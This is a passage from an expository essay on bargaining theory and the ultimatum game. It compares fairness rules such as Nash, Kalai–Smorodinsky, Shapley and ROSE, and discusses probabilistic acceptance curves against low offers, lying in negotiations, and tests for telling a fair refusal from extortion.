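Nash's conditions can also give different answers depending on whether they are applied to gains or to sacrifices. In Nalebuff's example, Bea wants a whole serving of broccoli and Abe wants only two thirds of it. The conditions give each of them half when applied to gains, but give Abe a third and Bea two thirds when applied to sacrifices. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Abe 40% and Bea 60% either way, so each gets three fifths of what they wanted. This is an advantage, since neither side can improve its share by redescribing the problem. Maximizing the sum of the fractions that Abe and Bea get of what they wanted has the same advantage, but it gives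 Abe everything he wants.

Some people conclude that the standard of fairness has to come from outside the game. If two people are dividing a bag of apples, one might ask for more because she is hungry and the other because he picked them. A list of each person's utilities doesn't show whose hunger matters more or who picked the apples. Their conclusion seems right if "fair" means what each person deserves. But a responder who mainly wants to avoid both exploitation and needless refusals needs only a figure that the other side also has reason to accept.

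### When more than two people are involved

The Shapley value divides what a group earns according to what each member adds. *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists three axioms behind it. Efficiency requires the players who contribute something to divide the whole amount among themselves. Symmetry means that renaming the players doesn't change what each one gets. Linearity means that a player's value in two games combined is the sum of that player's values in each.

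The Shapley value gives each player the average amount their arrival adds to what the group can earn, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. With two players and $10, whoever arrives second adds the whole $10, so each gets $5 on average. The calculation adds up what different people get, so it requires a common unit such as money. It therefore gives $5 in the worked example only by ignoring the responder's square-root utility.

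The Shapley value becomes more useful with a third person. In the used-car example, the seller values her car at $5,000 and the buyer values it at $8,000. Suppose a second buyer values it at $7,000. The Shapley value gives the seller $1,833 of the $3,000 gain, the first buyer $833 and the second buyer $333. The seller gets more than the $1,500 from an even split with one buyer, which fits with competition helping her. But the second buyer gets $333 even though the car goes to someone else. The seller and first buyer could keep that money by dealing without him, so a seller who insisted on the Shapley division might have trouble getting anyone to agree to it.

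### How threats move the disagreement point

All these rules depend on what happens if there is no deal. Nash's 1950 paper assumed that neither player could affect the other without the other's consent, so neither could threaten to make the other worse off. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) dropped that assumption and extended the theory to threats.

Suppose both players value money linearly, and the proposer can destroy $4 of the responder's own money if they don't reach a deal. At the disagreement point he gets nothing and she loses $4, so a deal over the $10 leaves them $14 better off in total. If they split this gain evenly, he gets $7 and she gets −$4 + $7 = $3. He gets $2 more than the $5 he would get without the threat, although he never carries it out.

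If carrying out a threat would reduce the other side's payoff by *h* and the threatener's by *c*, an even split of the gain from agreement earns the threatener an extra (*h* − *c*) / 2. The threatener therefore benefits from making any threat that would hurt the other side more. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the LessWrong writer Diffractor gives the example of a harm that the threatener could inflict at no loss and that the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid. Threatening it should bring in $500. Diffractor is criticizing the CoCo (cooperation and competition) value, which finds the disagreement point by having each side try to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. Anyone who bargains this way gives others a reason to invent worse and worse ways of hurting them.

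A better outside offer also moves the disagreement point, but the seller who says she will take a dealer's $5,400 really would take it. Diffractor first suggested using only fallbacks in which each side's action is its own best response if the talks fail. This excludes threats made only to win concessions. But many games have several such fallbacks, and the suggestion gives no clear way to choose among them or to extend the rule to larger groups. A reader also pointed out that people would gain by changing their own preferences beforehand so that harming the other side became their best response. Another idea was to use whatever really happens when bargaining fails, but people who always reach agreement never find out what that is.

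### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for random-order surplus extraction. It assumes at first that players can pay each other. In the two-player version, chance decides who has the initiative, as if that player moved first. He considers each of his possible moves and how the other player would respond if she only looked after herself. For each move, he works out what he could keep if he paid her just enough to respond in the way that makes their total as large as possible:

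*S*(move) = the largest total her replies allow − the most she could get for herself.

The player with the initiative claims the most he can. The other player grants him that much but proposes the pair of moves with the largest total, and keeps the rest. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what they get with and without the initiative. If *T* is the largest possible total and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the amounts the two players can claim with the initiative, player 1's ROSE value is *T*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2.

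Suppose a workshop owner's machine earns him $40 a day and makes noise that costs his neighbor $60. Their combined total is largest when the machine is off, and the neighbor can do nothing except pay. Under ROSE she pays him $40 to switch it off, which is what he would have earned by running it. Under the CoCo value she pays $50. Now suppose he buys a siren that is worth nothing to him and would cost her $500 if he used it. The CoCo payment rises to $300, since he could threaten to run the machine and the siren together. The ROSE payment stays at $40 because the siren adds nothing to what he could earn.

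Diffractor proves more generally that giving players the ability to destroy fixed amounts of each other's utility, however large, doesn't change anyone's ROSE value. Diffractor also proves that the shares add up to the largest possible total, that small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in shares, and that nobody gets less than they could guarantee by themselves. For the simple case where one player acts and the other can only pay, another proof shows that no other rule meets a short list of conditions, including resistance to threats of this kind. There is no equally satisfying proof for the general case. Nobody has proved that a ROSE solution always exists when players can't pay each other.

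For a simple division problem, ROSE compares how far each player falls short of their best possible outcome. In the worked example, it gives the responder about $4.44, which leaves the proposer 4.44 units short of his maximum and the responder about 1.05 units short of hers. Near that division, raising her utility by one unit would lower his by about 4.2, so the two shortfalls are equal at that exchange rate. Making disagreement more painful for her doesn't change the result as long as the $10 is all there is to divide. Under ROSE, the disagreement point matters only because it limits how much one side can demand before the other walks away.

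ROSE doesn't stop threats that depend on what the other player does, as Diffractor admits. Suppose the neighbor can install a free device that costs the workshop owner $100 if he runs the machine and nothing if he doesn't. When she has the initiative, running the machine is no longer profitable for him, so she can get it switched off without paying. When he has the initiative, she still pays $40. The average payment drops to $20. A device that imposed a $10,000 loss on him would have the same effect, so she gains nothing more from a crueler threat. Most people would sympathize with the neighbor, but under ROSE someone who used such a device against a harmless hobby would benefit just as much.

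If both sides develop threats like this, the result approaches an even chance of either side getting everything it wants. Diffractor has since reported a different rule that avoids the problem, but said it needs much more work.

### The baker's bread

A reader of Diffractor's ROSE proposal objected that it treats an honest baker badly. The baker has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. If throwing it away is worth nothing to him, under ROSE the customer pays one cent, just enough to make him prefer giving it to her. He spent $1 on ingredients, so he can't stay in business at that price.

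The baker could phone her before he bakes. He can still avoid spending the $1 then, so she would have to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 on days when she does. This gets complicated when she might want the bread badly or only slightly, and it works only if the baker can rely on her promise once the bread is in the oven.

The phone call still leaves the baker with a profit of one cent, however much the customer values the bread. The price also depends on how one describes the sale. Diffractor notes that when both sides must agree on the terms, ROSE puts the price halfway between their valuations, as the older rules do. For bread that is worth $3 to the customer and nothing to the baker once he has baked it, that is $1.50. Since the rule can give one cent or $1.50 for the same loaf, we need an independent way to decide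 which description is right. Neither price is guaranteed to cover what the baker spent earlier, so anyone who must invest up front should settle the price before investing.

### The figure that both sides expect

The two sides may not need the best theory of fairness if they can arrive at the same fair share. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) uses the term "focal point" for an answer that people converge on without talking. In one of his puzzles, two people each divide $100 into two piles and win a prize only if their divisions match. Of the 41 people he asked, 36 split the money fifty-fifty. The piles didn't belong to anyone, so the result shows that an even split stands out, not that people think it is fair.

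An even split also has an advantage in bargaining. If a responder demands $6 because she dislikes losing, the proposer can demand $6 for some reason of his own. When their positions are the same, whoever gets less under an unequal split can ask why the shares shouldn't be reversed. Schelling found that people often accept a focal point that is bad for them because they know the other side expects them to.

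The usual reply is that several rules treat the players symmetrically. They agree when the players' positions are identical but diverge when they aren't, as in the worked example:

| Rule | What it makes equal | Responder's share of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Money | $5.00 |
| ROSE | Shortfalls from each player's best outcome, at the local exchange rate | $4.44 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Fraction of each player's maximum utility | $3.82 |
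| Nash | Percentage change in utility from a small transfer | $3.33 |

Schelling's own work explains why having several symmetric solutions is a problem. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, people who have to find each other go to the crossroads, because "the house" doesn't identify a single place. In the same way, "the symmetric solution" doesn't identify a single number if there are four. Some division problems even have several ROSE solutions. The same difficulty arises without any utility theory in one of Schelling's tax puzzles, where two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must agree, without talking, on how to share a $25 tax. They could pay $12.50 each, or $10 and $15 in proportion to their incomes.

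Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies which norms are easiest to sustain when people can break them at some cost. Depending on the assumptions, the answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money.

Equal division still seems the best choice for strangers dividing cash. They can both see the money but not each other's utility functions, and the other rules in the table reward people for lying about their own. A responder who convinced the proposer that she valued money linearly would raise her Nash share from $3.33 to $5.

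### When the other side may use a different rule

The choice of rule often doesn't matter for small sums. Nash points out that many people value money roughly linearly over a small enough range, and his solution then gives both sides the same dollar profit. The other rules in the table do the same if neither side has a special advantage. A responder with a square-root utility for $10 is an extreme case. The rules are more likely to give different splits when the stakes are large for one side, as in Nalebuff's negotiation.

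When plausible fairness rules give different shares, a responder can work out her share under each. In the worked example, an offer of $4 is below her share under equal division or ROSE but above it under the other two rules, so the proposer may have a different idea of fairness. An offer of $1 is below her share under all four. She has good reason to treat the two offers differently, because if she always refused $4, both sides would lose a deal over an honest disagreement.

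A proposer can choose whichever fairness rule favors him and call it his honest opinion. The responder can ask whether he would accept the same rule with the roles reversed, or whether he has used it before when it cost him money. Agreeing on a rule before either side knows whom it will favor also helps. Two companies that expect to share many unpredictable savings could do this in their first contract.

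The players can also bargain over the rule itself. Suppose the proposer argues for the Nash solution and the responder for equal division. They agree that the responder will get at least $3.33 and the proposer at least $5, since both rules give them that much. This leaves $1.67 in dispute. If they treat these guaranteed amounts as the new disagreement point and apply their rules again, the responder gets a total of $4.17 under equal division of the remainder and about $4.14 under the Nash solution, which shrinks their disagreement to about two cents.

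This works only if both guarantees hold when the next round of talks fails. If the proposer can still threaten to destroy the whole $10, he can use that threat to argue over the last two cents. In an anonymous game with a single offer, the players can't negotiate about rules. The responder then has to guess what people in the proposer's position usually think is fair. That may not be half if the players paid for their roles, as in Güth and Tietz's auctions.

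## Setting how often to refuse

A responder who has settled on a fair share must still decide how to respond to lower offers. Refusing them all would lose her deals with people who honestly disagree slightly about what is fair, but accepting offers that are only a little low would encourage proposers to make them. Yudkowsky proposes accepting low offers some of the time, at a rate that leaves the proposer nothing to gain by making them.

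### Why a fixed line causes trouble

Suppose the responder considers $5 out of $10 her fair share, and the proposer arrives at $4.99 by slightly different reasoning. If she refuses everything under $5, they lose the whole $10 over a one-cent disagreement. Real disagreements are often larger. The four fairness rules give a responder with square-root utility between $3.33 and $5, so two people who are both trying to be fair could easily be a dollar apart.

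If a responder who insists on $5 decides to always accept $4.99 as well, a proposer who knows this has no reason to offer $5. If she always accepts $4, he offers $4. This kind of leniency only lowers her cutoff, and she still gives up a whole deal over a trivial difference when an offer falls just below it.

### The acceptance curve

In his wiki entry *Ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky suggests that the responder always accept an offer that reaches her fair share, and accept a lower offer with a probability that falls as the offer gets worse. Her acceptance curve gives the probability of accepting each size of offer. She wants these probabilities to be as high as possible without rewarding low offers.

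Call her fair share *F*. A fair deal leaves the proposer with 10 − *F*. If he offers a smaller amount *q* and she accepts with probability *p*, he keeps 10 − *q* when she accepts and gets nothing when she refuses. He gains nothing by the low offer if

*p* × (10 − *q*) ≤ 10 − *F*, which rearranges to *p* ≤ (10 − *F*) / (10 − *q*).

At exactly this rate, the proposer would do equally well with a low offer or a fair one, so she should accept slightly less often. Her policy is then unexploitable, meaning that he can't expect to gain by offering less than her fair share. When *F* is $5, she can accept $4 a little less than five times in six, or about 83% of the time.

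Yudkowsky gets the "slightly less" by raising 5 / (10 − *q*) to the power 1.01. This lowers each probability by a fraction of a percentage point, so the proposer's average earnings fall gradually as he offers less. The table compares Yudkowsky's curve with two other policies. Each cell gives the chance that the responder accepts, then the proposer's average earnings, then the responder's.

| Offer | Refuse everything under $5 | Accept with probability *q*/10 | Yudkowsky's curve |
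|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100%: $5.00, $5.00 | 50%: $2.50, $2.50 | 100%: $5.00, $5.00 |
| $4 | 0%: $0, $0 | 40%: $2.40, $1.60 | 83%: $4.99, $3.33 |
| $3 | 0%: $0, $0 | 30%: $2.10, $0.90 | 71%: $4.98, $2.14 |
| $2 | 0%: $0, $0 | 20%: $1.60, $0.40 | 62%: $4.98, $1.24 |
| $1 | 0%: $0, $0 | 10%: $0.90, $0.10 | 55%: $4.97, $0.55 |

All three policies are unexploitable because they make $5 the proposer's best offer. The middle one is very wasteful, since the responder turns down half of all fair offers. She could fix that by always accepting $5, but she would still refuse 60% of $4 offers, when refusing about 17% is enough to keep $5 the proposer's best offer.

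Making the curve steeper to try to get more than half can backfire. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post about using such curves, suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer would then do best by offering two thirds of the money, but the responder would accept that offer only four times in nine, so she would average about $2.96.

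### What an honest disagreement costs

Suppose the proposer sincerely believes that $4 is fair and offers it. Under Yudkowsky's curve, the responder refuses about 17% of the time, so the pair loses roughly $1.70 of the $10 on average. The proposer bears about a dollar of that loss and the responder bears the rest. If she refused everything under $5, the same disagreement would cost them the full $10. If their ideas of a fair offer differ by only a cent, they lose about two cents on average under the curve.

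These savings also make it easier for a policy of refusing to pay. By the earlier test, if uninformed proposers offer an amount *b*, a fixed threshold of $5 pays when the share *v* of proposers who know the policy and respond to it is greater than *b*/5. With the curve, the responder still gets some money from the uninformed ones. Ignoring the small safety margin, she averages

5*v* + (1 − *v*) × *b* × 5 / (10 − *b*),

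which is more than *b* whenever *v* is greater than *b*/10. The required share of informed proposers is therefore half what it was. If the others offer $3, the policy pays when 30% of proposers know about it, instead of 60%.

Another reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that the curve gets no higher offer from a rational proposer than a fixed threshold would, and that it tempts overly optimistic proposers to make low offers. Both points are correct. The curve does better only with proposers who would have offered too little anyway, because they disagree about what is fair or don't know the policy. Offering $4 costs a proposer less than a cent on average under Yudkowsky's curve, so anyone who overrates his luck or enjoys a gamble may well do it. The responder can make low offers more costly by accepting them less often. If she accepts $4 only 75% of the time, offering it costs the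 proposer 50 cents on average, but the average combined cost to both players of an honest one-dollar disagreement rises to $2.50.

### Making the dice believable

*Probabilistic Negotiation* recounts its writer's attempt to use the idea on his boss at a financial technology company, where he ran a risk analytics team. Before his annual review, he announced that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but would stay with only 90% probability after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

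The employee never showed his boss the roll, because a bad one would have given early notice that he was looking for another job. He offered to fix the random number in advance in a form he couldn't alter later, but the company didn't think it was necessary. One reader warned that in a workplace less used to thinking about risk, the announcement could have permanently damaged his colleagues' trust in him.

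A proposer who can't check the dice can't tell whether a responder who accepts $4 rolled well or gave in, a problem he doesn't have with a fixed threshold. He needs many deals to distinguish someone who accepts 83% of such offers from someone who accepts them all. DiGiovanni makes a related point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calling existing proposals for handling incompatible demands promising but seeing problems with incentives and with the credibility of commitments. As with any other refusal, the responder needs a way to bind herself, but here it must be to a lottery. She could do this by having a third party draw the number and report the result to both sides.

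### Why some waste is hard to avoid

Ideally, a rule would discourage unfair demands without ever wasting money. Stuart Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that a closely related goal is impossible. The proof covers procedures that choose an option, or a lottery among several, based on how much two players say they value each one. If the result is always on the Pareto frontier, and the players are treated equally when their reports are mirror images, then a player can sometimes gain by lying.

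The proof uses two cases. In one, three options are worth (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95) and (1, 0) to X and Y, and two inferior options are worth (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). The procedure has to pick (0.95, 0.95). Suppose Y claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to him. If the procedure then picks any lottery between it and (0, 1), Y really gets more than 0.95. To keep Y from gaining by lying, the procedure has to pick the option he lied about, the option worth (1, 0), or a lottery between those two.

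In the other case, the options are worth (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), so the procedure has to pick (0.55, 0.55). If X claims that the last two are worth 0.6 and 0.95 to her, the reported values are the same as after Y's lie, so the procedure has to give the same result. That result is really worth at least 0.6 to X, more than the 0.55 she would have got by being honest. So at least one of the two lies must benefit the person who tells it.

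A procedure can avoid this by giving up some of the gains. If a coin flip decides who chooses the outcome, nobody has a reason to lie, but in the first case each player would then average 0.5 instead of 0.95.

The proof shows only that lying benefits the liar in some situations. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, found that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a liar who knows an honest partner's preferences can get any option that both prefer to no deal, by claiming that all the others would be worse for him than no deal. The victim may end up barely better off than with no deal and still think the bargain was fair. Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* extends this to every bargaining solution, showing that the liar can get any outcome that the solution would give the honest player with some possible partner. The extended result doesn't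 assume that outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, so wasting money protects against lying only if the loss falls on the liar.

According to *Ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky came up with his proposal in response to Armstrong's proof. Under the proposal, players can make false claims about what is fair instead of about their utility, but occasional refusals remove the reward for doing so. He aimed to stay as close to the Pareto frontier as he could while keeping false claims unrewarded.

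The responder needs to know how much the proposer would keep, so the curve doesn't protect her against every lie. If he has $10 but says he has $6, he can offer $3 as an even split and keep $7. *Lying in negotiations* suggests finding out what the other side really values, hiding one's own preferences, or dealing with many people at once, so that no single lie works against all of them. One reader commented that people commonly do all three already.

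### Bargains with outcomes in between

The responder in the ultimatum game has to randomize because she can only accept or refuse. When a bargain allows more options, the two sides may be able to settle on something worse than a fair deal but better than no deal. Yudkowsky proposed such settlements earlier, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013).

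His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds by two programs that can read each other's code. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives them (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives them (8, 8). The second program might cooperate in only three rounds while expecting the first to cooperate in all four. That would give (9, 14), which is better for both than (8, 8). But if the first program accepts, every program that reads its code will demand the same terms.

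Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than a fair result only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair result. Suppose the first program treats (12, 12) as fair and the second treats (11, 13) as fair. They could settle on (10, 11). By each program's standard, the other is being slightly unreasonable but doesn't gain by it, and both do better than with (8, 8). To apply the rule, each side lists concessions, each worse for both than the last, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and looks for an outcome that the other's list also allows.

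Armstrong replied with a variant that wastes less. Each side states what it considers a fair outcome, and each then receives what the *other* side considers its fair share. The two programs would get 11 and 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). In a $10 game where the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer thinks she should get $4, she would get $4 and he would get $5. They would lose only the remaining dollar, compared with about $1.70 under the acceptance curve. (The ordinary game has no way to throw away just one dollar, so they would need different rules.)

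The weakness of Armstrong's variant is that neither side's statement affects its own payoff. A player who claims a larger share for himself reduces the other side's payoff without changing his own. A reader pointed out that this leaves his choice arbitrary, and that people with even a slight taste for hurting others would claim more. A player could also threaten to make a harsher claim, since carrying out the threat wouldn't reduce his own payoff. Yudkowsky's small penalty for each step away from fairness deals with the first problem, and is why a responder should accept slightly less often than the formula's limit. At the limit, the proposer would be as indifferent as a player in Armstrong's variant.

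*Cooperative Oracles* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) generalizes the idea to any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that is in everyone's fair set and that they can't improve for anyone without making it worse for someone else or leaving those sets. This could fail if the sets had nothing in common, so Garrabrant requires that each player always have some response he would regard as fair to himself, whatever the others do, and that his acceptable responses not change abruptly when the others change their behavior only slightly. Garrabrant proves that the fair sets then always overlap.

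One of his examples has two players who each think they deserve 1.1 units while the other deserves 0.8. For each unit that a player falls short of 1.1, he insists that the other fall a further 0.1 short of 0.8. If both end up with *u*, this means

*u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*),

so each gets about 0.77. Under Armstrong's variant each would get 0.8, so in this case the penalty that keeps them honest is cheap.

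Garrabrant's procedure protects only players who object to being exploited. In another example, one player considers any outcome fair as long as he himself cooperates. The procedure then allows a range of outcomes and gives no reason to choose one that is good for him.

### How human refusals compare

Yudkowsky applies the same test to the acceptance rates that Calvillo and Burgeno measured among California students, multiplying the chance that an offer is accepted by what the proposer would keep. He does this for all the students and for those who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose rates he read off a graph.

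| Offer | Proposer's average, all students | Acceptance rate, high scorers | Proposer's average, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

The students as a whole were barely unexploitable, since offering $4 earned a proposer six cents less than offering $5. The high scorers were exploitable, because a proposer who knew he was facing one would gain 57 cents on average by offering $4 instead of $5. To prevent this, the high scorers would have had to accept $4 no more than about 82% of the time.

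Whether a group passes depends on what share its members consider fair. If the Kenyan farmers considered half fair, they were exploitable, because the proposer did best by offering 40%. If they considered 40% fair, they passed easily.

Below $4, the students refused far more often than they needed to. Under Yudkowsky's curve they could have accepted 71% of $3 offers, but they accepted only 45%. He suggests that people may follow a rule like "give the proposer about as much, on average, as he tried to give me". Under that rule, a responder would accept an offer of *q* with probability *q* / (10 − *q*), which is 43% for $3 and 25% for $2, each about two percentage points below the students' rate. The rule fits less well for $4 and $1, where it gives 67% and 11%, but the students accepted 79% and 20%.

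### Responders who accept too readily

Yudkowsky thinks this harshness could make sense if some responders are "doves" who accept low offers readily. Suppose most people accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.90 with them, while doves accept it 90% of the time, so he averages $6.30. If he can't tell them apart, offering $3 is better for him than offering $5 once more than one responder in 14 is a dove.

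A curve close to the limit is even more fragile. Under Yudkowsky's own version, the proposer loses so little by offering $4 that the offer becomes worthwhile if just 1% of responders always accept it. A fixed threshold is much more robust, because $4 becomes the better offer only when more than five in six responders would accept it.

The others can make up for the doves by refusing more. If a fraction *d* of responders accept everything, the rest can accept an offer of *q* with probability at most

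((10 − *F*) / (10 − *q*) − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

If the fair share is $5 and a quarter of the population are doves, the limit for $4 drops from 83% to 78%. If half are doves, it drops to 67%, and an honest one-dollar disagreement with someone who isn't a dove costs the pair $3.33 on average. In this case the formula simplifies to *q* / (10 − *q*), which is the rule the students seemed to be following.

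The measured refusal rates already include any doves among the students. If the other students had been refusing just enough to make up for them, the overall refusal rate for $3 would have been close to 71%, not 45%. The students could still have adjusted to a world where half the people are doves, but only if people carry habits into the laboratory from places where doves are more common. Calvillo and Burgeno's data can't test that.

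As with other refusals among strangers, an anonymous responder gains nothing herself by refusing more often to make up for the doves. She loses less money by making herself recognizable, if she can. A proposer who knows how often she accepts each offer has no reason to care how many doves there are elsewhere, so she can go back to accepting $4 almost 83% of the time.

### When the proposer can try again

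The formula for the curve assumes that a refused proposer gets nothing, but outside the laboratory he can often make another offer. Suppose the responder accepts $1 half the time, and whenever she refuses it he offers $5, which she accepts. He gets $9 half the time and $5 the other half, so he averages $7 and she averages $3.

He can do better still by raising his offer gradually. If he starts at $1 and adds a dollar after each refusal, and she rolls again for each offer, accepting as often as the formula allows, he averages $8.33. They always reach a deal, but she averages only $1.67.

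The general condition includes what the proposer can still expect after a refusal. If this is worth *o* to him, the responder's policy is unexploitable when

*p* ≤ (10 − *F* − *o*) / (10 − *q* − *o*).

The table gives the limits for a fair share of $5.

| What a refused proposer can still expect | Accept $4 at most | Accept $1 at most |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 83% | 56% |
| $2 | 75% | 43% |
| $4 | 50% | 20% |
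| $4.50 | 33% | 11% |
| $5 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the proposer can always come back with an offer of $5. Any chance that the responder will accept a low offer then gives him a reason to try one first. Resolving to refuse only *low* offers after the first refusal doesn't help the responder, because the proposer who averages $7 never makes a second low offer.

One fix is to treat the first refusal as final and turn down even $5 afterward. This restores the original curve, but it rules out deals with people who have good reasons to improve their offers. A buyer might learn that the car is in better condition than he thought, or his other deal might fall through. The responder could make an exception for new information that she can check, though she can rarely check all of it.

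She can also refuse every low offer while the two sides are still haggling and decide at random only on the last one. Honest disagreements then do fairly little harm, and people can change their minds. But it is hard to know which offer is the last, because people say "final offer" even when they don't mean it. She needs a deadline or some other reason why he can't come back with another offer.

She can refuse less often if waiting is risky for the proposer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the deal will disappear before he can make another offer. A later $5 is then worth only $4.50 to him, and she can accept an offer of $4 up to a third of the time.

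A proposer who has other partners creates much the same problem. In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky mentions a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half the quantity. Suppose the fair price for 100 paper clips is $1 each, and the seller will sell only 50 at 80 cents. The buyer can get the other 50 from another seller on the same terms. He has then paid $80 for clips that should have cost $100, and neither seller has deterred him.

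The same thing happens when responders refuse at random. If a proposer can offer $4 to two responders in turn and needs only one to accept, each must accept no more than 59% of the time to keep the proposer's overall chance of a deal at five in six. With ten responders, the limit is about 16%, which is close to refusing every time.

If the proposer's alternative doesn't depend on anyone being lenient, the responder should reconsider her fair share before she starts refusing low offers more often. Suppose he has a sure $4 elsewhere. The deal with her then adds only $6, and splitting that evenly gives her $3 and leaves him with $7. An offer of $2 is now $1 below her fair share instead of $3, and she can accept it up to 75% of the time. If she kept insisting on $5, he would earn only $1 more by paying it than by leaving.

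But when the alternative is another responder who might accept the same low offer, a responder who lowered her fair share would reward the proposer for shopping around. Responders could instead tell each other whom they have refused and treat a repeated offer as if it were the first. They would then not have to refuse more often than a single responder does. This requires trust and record-keeping, and sellers who coordinate their answers to low bids may break competition law.

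## Telling a fair refusal from extortion

"Offer me $5 or we both get nothing" has the same form as "offer me $9 or we both get nothing". In both, the responder says she will hurt both players unless the proposer gives her what she wants. Game theorists often call any such announcement a threat. By that definition the acceptance curve is also a threat, since refusing $4 one time in six costs both players money.

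Many people who defend refusing unfair offers also say that one should never give in to threats, but these two rules can conflict. Suppose a man tells his girlfriend that he will leave her unless she washes the dishes. He gains by saying this if she usually gives in, but if she would just laugh, he would have to end the relationship over some dirty plates, so he has no reason to make the threat. Now suppose a proposer who was planning to offer $1 hears that the responder refuses anything under $5. If both follow the two rules to the letter, he should still offer $1, she should refuse it, and they both get nothing.

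One solution would be a definition of extortion that covers the $9 demand but not the $5 one. The table shows how five possible tests apply to a responder who wants only money, refuses purely as a matter of policy, and whose fair share is $5.

| Test | Refusing less than $5 | Refusing less than $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Would she refuse even if she had no way to threaten? | No | No |
| Does refusing cost her money? | Yes | Yes |
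| Does refusing leave the proposer worse off than if they had never met? | No | No |
| Is she demanding more than her fair share? | No | Yes |
| Does the wider culture treat her refusal as legitimate? | Usually | Rarely |

### Whether she would refuse anyway

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) proposes a test for courts deciding whether someone agreed to a contract under duress. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not happen if nobody could make the threat. Otherwise it is a warning, and hearing it can only help. For example, a car seller warns a buyer that she will sell to a dealer for $5,400 rather than accept his $5,300. She would do so even if she couldn't tell him, so he is better off knowing. Elhauge's example of a contrived threat is a doctor who finds Bill Gates in her emergency room and refuses to save his life for less than $1 billion.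 If she couldn't make that demand, she would treat him for her usual fee.

The test also covers commitments. Suppose a responder signs a contract to pay a friend $5 if she accepts less than $5. She would then lose money by accepting $1. On Elhauge's reading of Schelling, this would make her statement that she will refuse a warning, because she already has an independent reason to refuse when she makes it. Elhauge still calls the threat contrived, because the responder signed the contract only to be able to make it.

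In ordinary bargaining, however, both sides make contrived threats by this test. If the car seller couldn't hold out for more, she would accept barely over $5,000, and if the buyer couldn't hold out for less, he would pay nearly $8,000. Any price in between therefore depends on a contrived threat by each of them. Elhauge concludes that the test doesn't help here and that courts should enforce whatever the two agree on. The test doesn't help in the ultimatum game either, because a responder who cared only about money and couldn't hold out would take $1, and a proposer who couldn't hold out would settle for keeping $1.

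Responders who refuse out of anger often pass the test, since they would refuse even if they had said nothing. Dufwenberg and colleagues found some evidence on how common this is when they ran their share-or-grab game with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. The second player in this game can punish a grab by wiping out both payoffs. In half the sessions, that player could send a message first, and about 54% of messages contained a threat. Players who had made a threat punished 43% of grabs, compared with 18% for those who had sent something else.

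Elhauge suggests that making a threat can cause people to carry it out, which could explain this result. But part of the explanation may be that people inclined to punish were also inclined to threaten, since the overall rate of punishment was 30% whether or not players could send messages. In the basic version of the game, second players put the chance that they would punish a grab at 38% on average without messages and 45% with them, so most of their willingness to punish didn't depend on being able to threaten. However, someone who is furious at any offer under $9 would pass the test just as easily.

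### Cost and defaults

Another test is whether the person making a demand would lose by doing what they say they will do if refused. If so, the demand is a threat. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments gets some of its money back, so "pay your mortgage or lose the house" is not a threat in this sense, and a homeowner who ignored it on principle would soon lose the house. But a company that tells its cheapest supplier it will leave unless it gets a 5% discount is making a threat, because it would have to pay more elsewhere.

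The test doesn't distinguish refusing $1 from refusing $8, because each refusal costs the responder the money she was offered and so counts as a threat. It also misses some obvious cases of extortion. A robber may be safer if he kills a victim who resists, since a living victim can identify him, and the test would then not count "Your money or your life" as a threat.

A third test compares the outcome of the threatened act with some default, such as the two people never having met. A mugger threatens to leave his victim worse off than if they had never met, while a responder who refuses an offer leaves the proposer with whatever he had before. Because the proposer can always walk away, the responder can never extract more than his whole gain from the deal, but she can still demand $9 out of $10.

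The default can also be to help. A bystander who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond is threatening to do nothing, yet most people would call it extortion because they expect him to save the child. Elhauge discusses a real case with the same structure, *Post v. Jones*. In 1849, three whaling ships found a fourth stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before winter, and bought its whale oil for very little. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. It rejected the buyers' argument that the stranded ship was no worse off than if nobody had come to its aid.

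The standard payment under salvage law would still have given the buyers a large profit, so they would have taken the oil on those terms if they couldn't have insisted on better ones. The Court could therefore compare the buyers' price with a reasonable one, whereas two strangers dividing $10 have no such price to use for comparison.

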